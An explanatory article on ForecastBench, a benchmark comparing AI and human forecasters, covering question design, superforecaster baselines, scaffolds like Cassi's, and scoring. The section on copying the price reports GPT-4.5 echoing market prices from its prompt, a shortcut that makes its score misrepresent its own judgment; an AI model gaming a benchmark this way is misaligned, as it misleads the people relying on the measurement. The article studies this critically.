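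The system draws the questions ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people. Model teams see them only on the due date. Karger and colleagues chose 1,000 questions partly because nobody could answer that many by hand in a day, which makes it harder for a team to pass off human forecasts as a model's. They also wanted to limit the cost for small teams. The shared deadline is meant to give people and models the same information, although people who answer early miss the latest news.

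A thousand questions with correlated answers can provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones. If share prices fall sharply, most of the Yahoo! Finance questions in a round will resolve "no" together. Paleka and colleagues show how this correlation rewards gambling. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides whether every question has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of "yes". A forecaster who doesn't know the result should say 50% every time and will get a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who always says two-thirds can expect 0.22 if the chance is two-thirds and 0.33 if it is one-third. Their average of 0.28 is worse, but they beat the first forecaster half the time, so a lucky gambler may well come first on a crowded leaderboard.

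Karger and colleagues' significance tests treat questions as independent, which they acknowledge could make the results look more certain than they are. Besides guarding against leakage, new rounds of questions help with this problem, because a forecaster who gambles has to be lucky repeatedly to keep scoring well.

### Two questions from source to resolution

In November 2018, Metaculus asked whether the Cavendish banana would make up less than half of world banana exports in any year from 2018 to 2034. A fungus had ended the export trade in an earlier variety, the Gros Michel, and a related fungus was now attacking the Cavendish, which had replaced it. ForecastBench copied the question, its background and its rules into its question bank, along with the Metaculus crowd's current forecast, which it shows to some models. It froze this version on 12 July 2024 for forecasts due on 21 July.

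Each forecaster gives one probability. ForecastBench accepts whatever answer Metaculus decides on instead of checking banana exports itself. This saves a great deal of work, but the platforms' mistakes carry over into the benchmark, and Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has repeatedly settled markets wrongly or controversially. The banana question could resolve "yes" in any year, but it can't resolve "no" until the 2034 figures are out. Until it resolves, ForecastBench scores the forecast against the latest crowd forecast. Counting only resolved questions would bring back the Starship problem, because questions with distant deadlines that resolve early mostly resolve "yes".

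The question about Abbeville, a town in France, comes from a row of data that DBnomics republishes from Météo-France, the national weather service. The template adds the station's name to a question about the probability that the average temperature will be higher on a later date than on the due date, 21 July 2024. The frozen version includes the latest reading, 17.95°C. Forecasters give a separate probability for each of eight dates: 7, 30, 90, 180, 365, 1,095, 1,825 and 3,650 days ahead.

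Late July is usually one of the warmest parts of the year in northern France, so "no" is close to certain for 19 October 2024 and 17 January 2025. For the same week in later years, the answer is about equally likely to be yes or no unless 21 July 2024 was unusually hot or cold. Beyond checking the seasonal averages and the weather forecast for the due date, a forecaster can do little to improve the prediction. Once the temperature for each date is published, the nightly code compares the two numbers, and the answer can change if the provider revises its data. Five of the eight dates have passed, and the others fall in July 2027, 2029 and 2034.

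### Pairs of events

The other half of the original 1,000 were combination questions. Each one pairs two questions from the same source and requires the probabilities that both events happen, that only the first does, that only the second does, and that neither does. The bank contained about 6.2 million possible pairs.

The aim was to test whether a forecaster understands how events affect each other. In Karger and colleagues' example, a record high for the US stock market is probably unrelated to Spain winning the World Cup but closely related to whether the US enters a recession. If two unrelated events each have a 50% chance, each of the four possible outcomes has a 25% chance. If the events nearly always happen together, "both" and "neither" might each have a 45% chance and the other two outcomes 5% each. The forecast for each event is 50% in both cases, so questions about single events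 can't show whether a forecaster knows the difference.

Models did badly on pairs of related questions. The score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best version worsened from 0.122 on the single questions that people also answered to 0.131 once the organisers added the pairs, even though pairs are easier to score well on. Giving all four outcomes 25% earns a Brier score of 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% to a single question. Superforecasters improved from 0.096 to 0.076, although nobody had asked them about the pairs. The researchers multiplied the superforecasters' forecasts for the separate events as if the events were unrelated, which should have put them at a disadvantage.

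By October 2025, the rounds had shrunk to 500 questions. Bastani and colleagues describe 250 from data series and 250 from platforms, the same as the old number of single questions, so FRI seems to have dropped the pairs, which would have saved a lot of computing. According to Karger and colleagues, a model had to produce about 11,250 forecasts per round, and each pair of dataset questions needed 32, four for each of eight dates. Pairs accounted for 9,000 of the total.

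It was still a loss, because pairs are closer to the questions policymakers have. Dividing the probability that both events happen by the probability of the first gives the probability of the second if the first happens. A minister who wants to know what a new law will do needs a conditional forecast like this, but it must also separate the law's effect from the effects of whatever caused the law to pass. After talking to people at FRI, Alexander reported in November 2026 that the institute had tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The models seemed not to fully understand the concept. FRI is working on a new experiment, with results a few months away.

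Researchers can also use related questions to score a model without waiting for the outcomes. A group that included Wang and Tramèr checked whether a model's forecasts contradict each other. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, someone could bet against both at those odds and be guaranteed a profit. This check can't replace scoring against real outcomes, because a model's forecasts could be perfectly consistent and still wrong.

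### Whether these are the questions people need answered

Good Judgment complains that the questions have little to do with decision makers' needs. It points out that nobody would hire superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a town, because weather models do that. Its clients bring new geopolitical situations and emerging risks with little data behind them. The dataset templates are also now public, so developers can prepare for them in ways the superforecasters of 2024 could not.

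Good Judgment thinks that many platform questions are just dataset questions "in market clothing". In July 2026, it gave two examples that FRI had used: whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A sports database can settle the first, and climate records can settle the second.

The warmest-July example is convincing because past temperatures and the first weeks of the month provide much of the answer. The Messi example is weaker because goals at one tournament depend on injuries, team selection and the draw. A public record can settle the question, but that is true of any question a stranger can score, including one about an election. The more important test is whether most of the forecast can also be made from past data. Good Judgment lists European Central Bank interest rates as a typical dataset topic, yet in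 the same article it cites its forecasters' record on US interest rates as proof of their judgment.

Other researchers agree with the company about the templates, though. Paleka and colleagues say that much of ForecastBench measures skill on a few data series more than general judgment. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) similarly complain in *Introducing FORECAST* that the questions in forecasting benchmarks are often artificial and don't reflect real needs. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts part of this criticism. It wrote in July 2026 that platform questions are in some ways the better test of human-like skill, because models are particularly good at looking up data and working out base rates.

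Rare events create a further problem that better topics alone wouldn't fix. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 toss-up questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance, where lower scores are better. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the toss-ups scores about 0.125. One who gives every rare event a 5% chance but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the toss-ups wins easily, with about 0.10. A government worried about wars and pandemics would probably prefer the first forecaster. Adding more questions about emerging risks to ForecastBench would therefore barely change the ranking unless FRI also gave them more weight.

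Good Judgment would prefer a competition in which public and private decision makers nominate the topics, forecasters update as news arrives, and questions come in several formats. It also wants someone to test skill at deciding what to ask. In its own trials, AI systems wrote questions that relied on non-existent data or had ambiguous rules for settling them.

### Automation and the limits of yes or no

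FRI argues for automation mostly because it keeps the benchmark going. Bastani and colleagues say the benchmark runs with very little manual work, so it can follow AI progress for years. It can also include far more questions than a few staff could write and judge. Good Judgment's version would need people to collect topics, agree on wording and settle disputes for each round, and a project that started with $100,000 could hardly have paid for that every fortnight. A small set of questions from decision makers, scored separately from the automated ones, would be affordable and would show whether leaderboard scores predict performance on the questions decision makers care about.

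Automation doesn't require yes/no answers, however. In 2022, Autocast already included multiple-choice questions and questions with numbers or dates as answers. Halawi and colleagues used only yes/no questions, splitting each multiple-choice question into several, and ForecastBench kept that format. Bastani and colleagues list this as a limitation, because the benchmark can't include questions such as what GDP growth will be or which party will win a German election. Good Judgment says most of its client work needs probabilities for a range of outcomes.

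Quantile questions would fill part of the gap. A forecaster might have to name a figure such that the change in Apple's share price over the next week has a 95% chance of falling below it. About 95% of outcomes will fall below a good forecaster's figures, and scoring can penalise a forecaster who always names absurdly high figures for how far they are from the outcomes. The existing data series would suit these questions well because the nightly code already collects the numbers.

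In July 2026, FRI said it would introduce quantile questions and updated dataset questions that autumn, but it does not appear to have announced either launch by early December. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) is a separate test in which models give ranges for quantities in areas such as economics and public health.

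## Collecting the human forecasts

### Two surveys in July 2024

To compare models with people, Karger and colleagues surveyed superforecasters and members of the general public in July 2024. Both groups answered questions from the same set of 200, sampled from the single questions given to the models.

| | General public | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 39 |
| Questions for each person | 20, chosen at random | 20, chosen at random, with the option of answering more |
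| Time | One hour | Nine days |
| Contact with other forecasters | None | From about halfway through |
| Responses per question | 49 on average, at least 40 | 8 on average, at least 3 |
| Pay | $10, after a separate $5 introductory survey | At least $1,000, plus bonuses for individual accuracy |

The team recruited the public through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a website for paid studies. The introductory survey collected demographic details and included a few forecasting and comprehension tasks. The team then excluded people who had answered suspiciously fast or whose internet address appeared on many responses. The public sample therefore consisted of internet users who signed up for a paid study and passed these checks, and they were probably more careful than a random sample. The data documentation also lists a field for answers suspected of coming from a language model, since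 such answers would defeat the purpose of a human baseline.

A typical participant had to give and explain about 90 probabilities in an hour, which leaves 40 seconds for each. The total was so high because about half of each person's questions came from data series and needed a probability for each of eight dates. One of these questions asked whether the rating of the chess player Sarasadat Khademalsharieh, then 2489, would be at least 1% higher on each date.

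The superforecasters had more time and answered more questions than the team had asked them to. If all 39 had answered only their 20 assigned questions, each question would have had about four responses. The average was eight, so roughly half of the responses were to questions that people had chosen themselves. They presumably chose questions they knew something about or found interesting. If a less interesting question got only three responses, the group's forecast for it was the middle one, which is a single person's opinion.

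People answered only 200 questions because of the cost. The superforecasters' base pay was $39,000, or about $24 per response, compared with 50 cents per response in the main public survey. Spreading the assigned work over all 500 single questions would have left fewer than two superforecasters on each. The surveys included no pairs of events because each pair needs up to 32 probabilities, which would have stretched the superforecasters even further.

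The survey also showed people the freeze value, which was the market forecast or data reading that the team had recorded on 12 July. For example, one question was whether a politician would blame a deepfake for losing a major election in a G20 country before 2025, and the public survey showed the Metaculus crowd's forecast of 29% just above the answer box. Superforecasters started with a similar survey and could look up the number anyway. The human forecasts on market questions are therefore not independent of the markets. Good Judgment complains that some models copy market prices, but some of the human forecasters may have copied them too.

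### A crowd's median against one model

ForecastBench scores each human group on its median forecast, the middle one when the forecasts are in order. A few bad answers usually have little effect on a median, which is useful in an online survey, where someone may misread the question or type anything to finish. If five people answer 5%, 10%, 10%, 15% and 100%, the average is 28% but the median is 10%.

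Combining forecasts also usually makes them more accurate. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117, while their median of 0.7 scores 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the median again does better than the average member, by the same 0.027. For the mean forecast, this is a mathematical rule:

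average of the individual scores = score of the mean forecast + average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean.

The last term is never negative, so the mean forecast always scores at least as well as the average member, and its advantage grows as people disagree more. The median doesn't have this guarantee, but it usually scores better than the average member too.

When the Forecasting Research Institute announced its October 2025 update, a reader commented on the post that it was a bit unfair to compare one model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. The reader suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people.

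The reader is right if the aim is to find out whether a model forecasts better than a person. But someone who needs a forecast can hire a group, and may only care whether a machine can replace it. In that case, the machine side should be allowed a crowd too, since running a few more models costs little. Karger and colleagues tried this in 2024, combining nine forecasts from three models and three prompts. The combination didn't reach the top ten on the human question set, but its prompts left out the market forecasts, which seven of the eight model entries in the top ten had received.

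Individuals are hard to compare in the 2024 data because each superforecaster answered a different selection of questions, and some will have had easier ones. Metaculus can compare individuals more easily because its professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, all answer the same questions. It published the results for early 2026 as *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026). Nine of the ten Pros outscored every individual bot that season, but Wilson later reported that only four did in the summer season.

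Combining forecasts helped the bots as well. In the spring season, Metaculus found that the best single bot trailed the team of Pros by 4.5 points per question, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2 points. The results are noisy, but they suggest that a good part of a single bot's deficit can come from comparing one forecaster with a team. Teams of more than about ten bots did worse because the added bots were weaker forecasters.

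The objection therefore matters most for the 2024 results and for ForecastBench's separate leaderboard of models without added tools. It matters less for the July 2026 claim of parity because, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, itself combines forecasts from several models.

The public's median needs the same caution because it combines forecasts from about 49 people and doesn't represent what an ordinary person would forecast. The superforecasters' median combines only eight forecasts, so pooling probably improved the public's result more. The gap in skill between one superforecaster and one member of the public is therefore probably larger than the gap between the two medians.

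### How much the superforecasters worked together

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by teams of superforecasters, has two main objections to the human baseline, one of which is that the superforecasters lacked the working conditions that make them good. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment wrote that they "did not work in teams" and had to answer many questions under severe time pressure. In July 2026, it described them as "working largely alone, with minimal updating".

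Karger and colleagues report that the superforecasters began alone but moved into a group stage roughly halfway through the nine days. They could then see one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss each question and change their answers. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement. "Largely alone" is easier to defend, because the group stage lasted only four or five days and the bonuses rewarded individual accuracy, so nobody earned more by improving someone else's forecast. Karger and colleagues do not report how much the superforecasters discussed the questions or how often they changed their minds.

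ForecastBench's forecasters collaborated less than those in the Good Judgment Project, where elite teams of twelve worked together for a whole forecasting season. On average, eight people could discuss a ForecastBench question, and for some questions only three could. The company Good Judgment says that even its most basic commissions typically put 16 or more superforecasters on each question and include red teams to attack the reasoning. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the company is describing its own product.

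The complaint about time pressure seems weaker, and "severe" seems too strong a word for it. Forecasters had nine days to answer twenty questions, or about two a day, although half of the questions needed eight probabilities each. The average superforecaster answered about 41 questions, or between four and five a day, but the extra ones were optional. The ForecastBench schedule was still tighter than that of Metaculus, which gives its Pros about one question a day.

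Good Judgment also objects that the benchmark leaves out advanced ways of combining forecasts. FRI could learn a lot about this without surveying anyone, by applying the Good Judgment Project's statistical methods to the individual forecasts from 2024 in place of the plain median and checking whether the human score improves. It would have to choose the method in advance, because trying several and keeping the best would inflate the human score.

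### One forecast or many

Superforecasters normally revise their forecasts as news arrives. In the ForecastBench survey they could do so only until 21 July 2024, although some questions ran for months or years. A superforecaster who gave a company's shares a 60% chance of being higher in January could not change it if the company issued a profit warning in October.

The models in that round couldn't revise their forecasts either, but this rule may have hurt the humans more if, as Good Judgment believes, updating is a large part of their skill.

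The continuing competition that the company wants would be closer to how organisations use forecasts, but it would not necessarily help the humans. A model can reconsider a thousand questions every night, while people get tired and have other jobs, so a contest that rewards constant attention would partly measure who has the most time. A single deadline tests judgment more narrowly and costs much less, because FRI needs people's attention for nine days instead of a year.

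### A baseline frozen in 2024

Good Judgment also objects that the human forecasts are old. AI systems keep improving, but the superforecasters' forecasts still come from a single survey in July 2024. FRI acknowledged this problem in its July 2026 post. Because people and current models have answered different questions, the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment complains that FRI buried this caveat deep in a thread on X, but it is the first caveat listed in the post.

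Some superforecasters in FRI's February 2026 survey had already raised the issue. Good Judgment quotes one respondent who pointed out that FRI tests many AI systems every two weeks, so "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Any fixed target has this weakness, although it would matter less if several unrelated systems crossed the mark together.

It is also unclear how well superforecasters would do today. They can now use much better AI tools than they could in 2024, so a new panel might set a higher standard. But that standard would be harder to interpret, since some of the "human" forecasts would be partly a model's work. The 2024 survey probably comes closer to measuring people without AI help than any survey FRI could run now. FRI could split its next panel at random, allow only half to use AI, and report both scores.

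Karger and colleagues originally wrote of surveying the public and superforecasters "periodically", but there has been only one superforecaster round in two years. Cost only partly explains this. Paying 39 superforecasters at the 2024 rate every fortnight would cost about $1 million a year, ten times the original grant. One round a year would cost $39,000 plus bonuses and staff time, which seems affordable given FRI's funding, even if the staff time is considerable.

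By early December, FRI did not appear to have announced the new superforecaster survey it had promised for autumn 2026. Alexander, who had recently talked to people at FRI, was still citing the July comparison on 19 November. FRI may have run the survey but not yet published results, since even the shortest dataset questions take a week to resolve and market questions can take much longer.

Even with the same design, a new round of forecasts on current questions would remove most of the need for extrapolation, at least for a while, and would show whether the 2024 baseline still holds. That makes it more useful than Good Judgment suggests when it says such a round would "merely reset the clock". Settling the argument about teamwork would require a different design, in which FRI assigned some superforecasters to proper teams and others to work alone, as the Good Judgment Project did.

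### Metaculus's professional forecasters

Metaculus updates its human baseline by collecting new forecasts in most seasons of FutureEval. It has published results comparing Pros with bots for six seasons since the third quarter of 2024, but lists none for autumn 2025. It chooses the Pros for their record on its platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

In the spring 2026 season, ten Pros worked on 100 questions. Metaculus drew the questions at random from each week's upcoming bot questions and later dropped one as ambiguous. The Pros had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments. The bots had to answer within the last hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus used the forecasts standing when the question closed. For yes/no questions, it compared the Pros' median forecast with the bot team's median.

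This meets several of the objections to ForecastBench. Both sides answer the same questions at nearly the same time, both are crowds, and the humans can talk to each other from the start. The organisers choose the ten bots for the team by their scores on 227 other questions, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the questions it shares with the Pros. Of the 99 questions that counted, 27 asked for a number and 9 were multiple choice, rather than yes/no.

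This approach makes the test smaller and limits it to short-term forecasts. Ninety-nine questions were too few to show whether the Pros' narrow lead in the spring was real. Every question also had to resolve within a few months, so the results don't cover forecasts several years ahead, which ForecastBench does collect. Good Judgment also mentions the short horizons, but praises Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark up to date.

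## Running the models and deciding what information they get

### The system from Steinhardt's lab

In early 2024, language models performed poorly at forecasting on their own, so Halawi and colleagues built the system that ForecastBench later reused. Most of the 14 models they tested without news scored about the same as, or worse than, always answering 50%. The best, a version of GPT-4, had a Brier score of 0.208, compared with 0.149 for the crowds on the forecasting platforms.

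To find news, the system first has a language model write search queries, some directly from the question and some after breaking it into smaller questions. For an election, the direct queries find polls, and the smaller questions lead to articles on campaign money, the economy and world events. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper model, then rates each article's relevance from only its title and first 250 words, which cut costs by 70%. It summarises the relevant articles, and the forecasting model receives the best 15 summaries.

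The scratchpad comes next. It is a prompt that makes the model write out its reasoning before it answers. The model rephrases the question, lists reasons for yes and for no, weighs them and makes a first forecast. It then checks whether that forecast is overconfident or underconfident, considers how often similar events have happened, and gives a final number.

Halawi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4, training it further on selected examples. They generated 73,632 forecasts with written reasoning on older questions and looked for ones that had beaten the crowd. Keeping all of these would have encouraged overconfidence, because an unjustified 99% scores better than a sensible 80% whenever the event happens. So they dropped forecasts more than 15 percentage points away from the crowd's and averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's. This left 13,253 examples, of which they could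 afford to use 6,000.

The final forecast averages six individual forecasts and limits the influence of extreme ones. Three of the six come from ordinary GPT-4 with different scratchpads, and the other three come from the fine-tuned model.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Human crowd | 0.149 |
| Full system | 0.179 |
| System without fine-tuning | 0.186 |
| System without fine-tuning or news | 0.206 |

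News made by far the biggest difference. Fine-tuning took a lot of work and improved the score by only 0.007. Without news or fine-tuning, the system was barely better than plain GPT-4, so the carefully chosen prompts seem to have added very little.

The system did worst relative to the crowd on questions where the crowd was nearly certain, because the system rarely gave very low probabilities. The researchers suspected that safety training had made the model hedge. When the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the two scored about the same. Averaging their forecasts, with four times as much weight on the crowd's, improved the crowd's score from 0.149 to 0.146, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the crowd's lacked.

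### ForecastBench's seven conditions

Karger and colleagues adopted the lab's prompts and its news system, which used GPT-3.5 Turbo to assess the relevance of articles. They left out fine-tuning and tested the models as released.

They tested the models under seven conditions, which differed in their prompts and the information supplied. The simplest was a zero-shot prompt, which requested a number without any written reasoning. The prompt described the model as "an expert superforecaster" and required a probability "UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES". Five other conditions added the scratchpad, news, the freeze value (the market forecast or data reading from ten days earlier) or some mixture of these. The seventh combined forecasts from several models.

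The table shows Brier scores for the combination and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the 2024 comparison. Market and dataset questions each count for half the score.

| Condition | 200 single questions | All 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.150 | 0.163 |
| Scratchpad | 0.136 | 0.144 |
| Scratchpad and news | 0.139 | 0.154 |
| Zero-shot and freeze values | 0.131 | 0.143 |
| Scratchpad and freeze values | 0.122 | 0.123 |
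| Scratchpad, news and freeze values | 0.127 | 0.143 |
| Three models and three prompts, with news | Outside the top 50 | 0.155 |

Freeze values improved Claude's scratchpad score on the 200 questions from 0.136 to 0.122. All of the gain came from market questions, where the score went from 0.133 to 0.107. The score on dataset questions was 0.138 in both conditions, presumably because the team used the same forecasts.

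The scratchpad helped Claude, but it isn't clear that it helped every model. With freeze values, GPT-4 Turbo did better without the scratchpad on the 200 questions (0.128 against 0.150) but better with it on the full set (0.126 against 0.144). Two hundred questions are probably too few for choosing between prompts. Prompts written by superforecasters did no better than the lab's. One took the model through 15 steps, including finding a base rate and converting odds into a probability. Given the same news, Claude scored 0.143 with that prompt, 0.140 with a shorter one and 0.139 with the lab's scratchpad.

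### Why news didn't help

News didn't help on ForecastBench, which is puzzling because it had been the most valuable part of the Berkeley system. This may be partly because half the score comes from dataset questions, such as the temperature at a French weather station, which news articles rarely help predict. But news didn't help with market questions either. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 0.114 on market questions with or without it.

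When models also had the market price, news made their forecasts worse. GPT-4o's score on market questions worsened from 0.069 to 0.084, and Claude's from 0.078 to 0.101. The models may have treated the articles as a reason to move away from a price that already reflected the same news.

The earlier test may also have exaggerated the value of news. It used past questions, where search results can reveal what happened later, and some of its simulated forecasts came shortly before the outcome, when news is most informative. ForecastBench also sorted its summaries by date, although Halawi and colleagues had got better results sorting by relevance.

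On the full set, the combination of three models scored 0.068 on market questions, better than any single model, but 0.242 on dataset questions, hardly better than always answering 50%. Each of its three models did much better on dataset questions when given the scratchpad and news. Many missing answers may explain both scores, because ForecastBench fills gaps with 50% on dataset questions and with the crowd's forecast on market questions. If so, part of the combination's market score came from the crowd's forecasts.

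### Two leaderboards

The two leaderboards that Bastani and colleagues introduced in October 2025 differ in the help and information that models get. The Baseline leaderboard covers plain models without search tools, fine-tuning or market prices. The Tournament leaderboard allows any scaffold, and FRI includes the market price in the prompt for its own entries. In its runs for both leaderboards, FRI gives models the latest value of the data series, but by October 2025 it was not giving them news.

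Because FRI keeps its prompts basic and constant, the Baseline scores probably understate what the models can do. The separation may also be hard to maintain, because Bastani and colleagues expect that more capable models could start searching for information, including market prices, on their own.

According to Bastani and colleagues, outside teams enter the Tournament by emailing FRI for access and writing code that reads the question file. They can practise on an earlier round. Each team decides what information its models get, so looking up current market prices is allowed. Teams see early results on a preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 dataset questions have resolved.

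### Cassi and the value of a scaffold

The top system in July 2026 came from the company Cassi AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the system writes sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current information, and filters it for relevance and recency. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final forecast.

Most of this would have been familiar to the Berkeley team in 2024. The main difference is the last step, where a model reads the reasoning behind each forecast and can discount one based on a misread article. An average would give that forecast the same weight as a well-argued one. FRI reports only incremental improvements between January and July, so much of Cassi's success may come from using much better models in a fairly old design.

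Cassi has also done well in the summer Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows it in fourth place on 20 August, while the contest was still running. De Neufville works with Preseen, another AI forecasting company.

Scaffolds matter more than they used to. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in Metaculus's first four seasons of bot tournaments, using one of the best models mattered most. By autumn 2025 nearly everyone did, and the review estimates that a good scaffold was then worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Metaculus's own plain bots, which use a single prompt, have slipped accordingly. The best of them came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th that autumn, and 18th in the *FutureEval spring results* for 2026. In November 2026, Alexander similarly estimated that ordinary models were about six months behind specialised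 forecasting systems.

The Metaculus review also found that repeated searching works better than a single round of retrieval. A system that reads some articles before deciding what to look for next can follow up a surprising fact. ForecastBench's original news condition could not do this, which may be another reason it failed.

### Copying the price

When Bastani and colleagues published their update in October 2025, GPT-4.5 was the best model on market questions, even though FRI had tested several newer models since its release in February. They found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point.

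The exact matches are better evidence of copying than the correlation is. Many prices are close to 0% or 100%, so the forecasts of any two sensible forecasters will be highly correlated. But a forecaster working independently would be unlikely to match the price exactly on a fifth of the questions.

Copying market prices from the prompt is a reasonable strategy, because these prices are usually accurate. But it makes the score nearly useless as a measure of the model's own judgment, and it can hide progress. On market questions, the best Tournament scores were improving by 0.015 Brier points a year, compared with 0.036 on the Baseline leaderboard, where models weren't given market prices.

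The 2024 results already showed signs of the problem. Karger and colleagues included a dummy forecaster that repeated the crowd's forecast on every market question. It scored 0.073 on the market questions in the human set, better than the best model's 0.095. The comparison somewhat favored the dummy. The dummy used the crowd forecast from the due date, ten days newer than the one in the prompts, and ForecastBench scored unresolved questions against a later crowd forecast, which was likely to be close to the earlier one.

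### Does anyone beat the price?

In August 2026, the pseudonymous forum user Dominus tested this on the Tournament data in *The Copier Line*. Dominus used 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions and took the 527 entries with at least 50 such questions each. For each forecast, Dominus subtracted the market price's squared error from the entry's, then averaged the differences for each entry. An average below zero means the entry was more accurate than the market price. To see how much each average depended on luck, Dominus recalculated it 2,000 times with random samples of that entry's questions.

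With 527 entries, a few will look good by chance, so Dominus corrected for running many tests. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the price, by 0.022 and 0.017 Brier points respectively.

Dominus's headline, that 442 forecasters "scored worse than the price they were shown", is partly wrong because the test compared them with the price on the due date. The price in the prompts was ten days older and less accurate. On 3,175 questions where both prices are known, the newer one scored 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. A model scoring 0.080 on those questions would have done better than the price it was shown but still been counted as doing worse. Dominus also makes the comparison with the older price, and the result is milder. Of 273 entries on the published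 leaderboard, 204 scored no better than they would have by copying the price shown.

Which price is fairer depends on whether the entry can look up the newer one. Dominus reports that FRI defended the newer price by saying that Tournament systems can look it up with their tools. That makes sense for outside teams, but FRI's own plain models had no way to see it.

The finding that nobody beat the price is also weaker than it sounds, because the test could easily miss a forecaster with a modest but real advantage. An entry's *p*-value is the chance that it would get a lead at least as large as it did if it had no real advantage. Under the correction, a single outstanding forecaster needed a *p*-value below about 0.0001, and Cassi's was 0.004. By a rough calculation, Cassi's lead over the price would have had to be 50% larger to pass.

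Dominus argues that Cassi's uncorrected *p*-value still deserves weight because FRI had singled Cassi out three weeks earlier. But FRI singled it out for coming out ahead on market questions, based on mostly the same data. The argument is stronger for the superforecasters, whom FRI chose as a point of comparison before anyone knew their scores. Their *p*-value was 0.017, from only 57 resolved market questions. Cassi's results on questions from later rounds would be a better test.

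The evidence that most entries fail to beat the price is much stronger. FRI runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Dominus compared 30 such pairs and found that the price helped in 29. On the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100, the median market score rose from 51.5 to 68.1. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so a typical model in these runs would have done better by copying it.

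It is harder to tell whether outside teams fetch live market prices, because they don't have to disclose it. Good Judgment suspects that some do. One anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of the newer market price on 67% of its forecasts. But half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where forecasters can easily come close to the market price without copying it.

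A forecaster can also be useful without beating the market price. The Berkeley system was clearly worse than the human crowd, but combining their forecasts improved on the crowd's alone. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found the same with a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. It did worse than the consensus on heavily traded markets, but combining the two beat the consensus alone. ForecastBench could average each entry with the market price and report how much this improves on the price's score. An entry that copied the price exactly would add nothing, so this measure would separate copying from independent information better than the current ranking does.

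### What FRI has said and changed

FRI itself disclosed most of the problem. The original paper reported that the top models had all been given the crowd's forecast, and the October 2025 update described GPT-4.5's behaviour as a shortcut that reveals little about its abilities. FRI's main remedy was the Baseline leaderboard, which Bastani and colleagues said "tells the real story on market questions".

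Dominus wants FRI to mark on the Tournament leaderboard the score a forecaster would get by copying the market price. This would take little work, because the scoring code already calculates most of what it needs, and readers could see at once which entries improved on that price.

According to Dominus, FRI now plans to retire the Baseline leaderboard. That may be reasonable if few people will use a model without search in the future, but it would remove the main public record of how well models forecast without market prices. FRI could preserve that record by still running a few plain models without prices and publishing their scores.

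## Scoring forecasters who answered different questions

Superforecasters answered ForecastBench questions in July 2024, and a system that entered in May 2026 answered a completely different set. To rank them on one leaderboard, FRI has to turn each set of forecasts into a single score and estimate how much of the difference between the scores comes from the questions.

### From forecasts to an overall score

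FRI averages a forecaster's Brier scores separately for market questions and dataset questions, then takes the mean of the two averages. A forecaster who averages 0.08 on market questions and 0.14 on dataset questions gets 0.11 overall.

Dominus points out that the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions together carry the same weight as their 521 dataset results, which count each resolution date separately. One market question therefore matters about nine times as much as one dataset result. The market average is much less certain than the dataset average. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard of 20 April 2026, where the superforecasters' 95% confidence interval on the Brier Index ran from 76.3 to 85.8 for market questions and from 62.6 to 65.2 for dataset questions.

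In the original design, Karger and colleagues scored open market questions provisionally against the previous day's crowd forecast. If a model forecast 30% and the crowd forecast later moved to 60%, the model's provisional score was (0.3 − 0.6)² = 0.09. If the true probability *p* was 60%, the model's final score would average 0.33, because scoring against the actual outcome adds an unavoidable *p*(1 − *p*), here 0.24. Provisional scores therefore looked better than final ones, and forecasters could improve them by staying close to the crowd.

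By 2026 the leaderboard counted only resolved market questions. This removed the reward for agreeing with the crowd but brought back part of the Starship problem, because a forecaster who leans towards "yes" can score too well until the slower questions resolve.

FRI also has to decide how to score questions a model leaves unanswered. The original rule filled gaps in market questions with the crowd's forecast. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that this might seem too generous, but they didn't want anyone to gain an advantage just by collecting prices from the platforms' websites. Under this rule, a model that skipped every market question in the human set would have tied with the dummy forecaster that repeated the crowd's forecast, ahead of every real model. Karger and colleagues report that the top models answered every question, so this didn't affect the top of the ranking. According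 to Dominus, entrants must now answer at least 95% of questions, and FRI fills the remaining gaps with a forecast of 50%.

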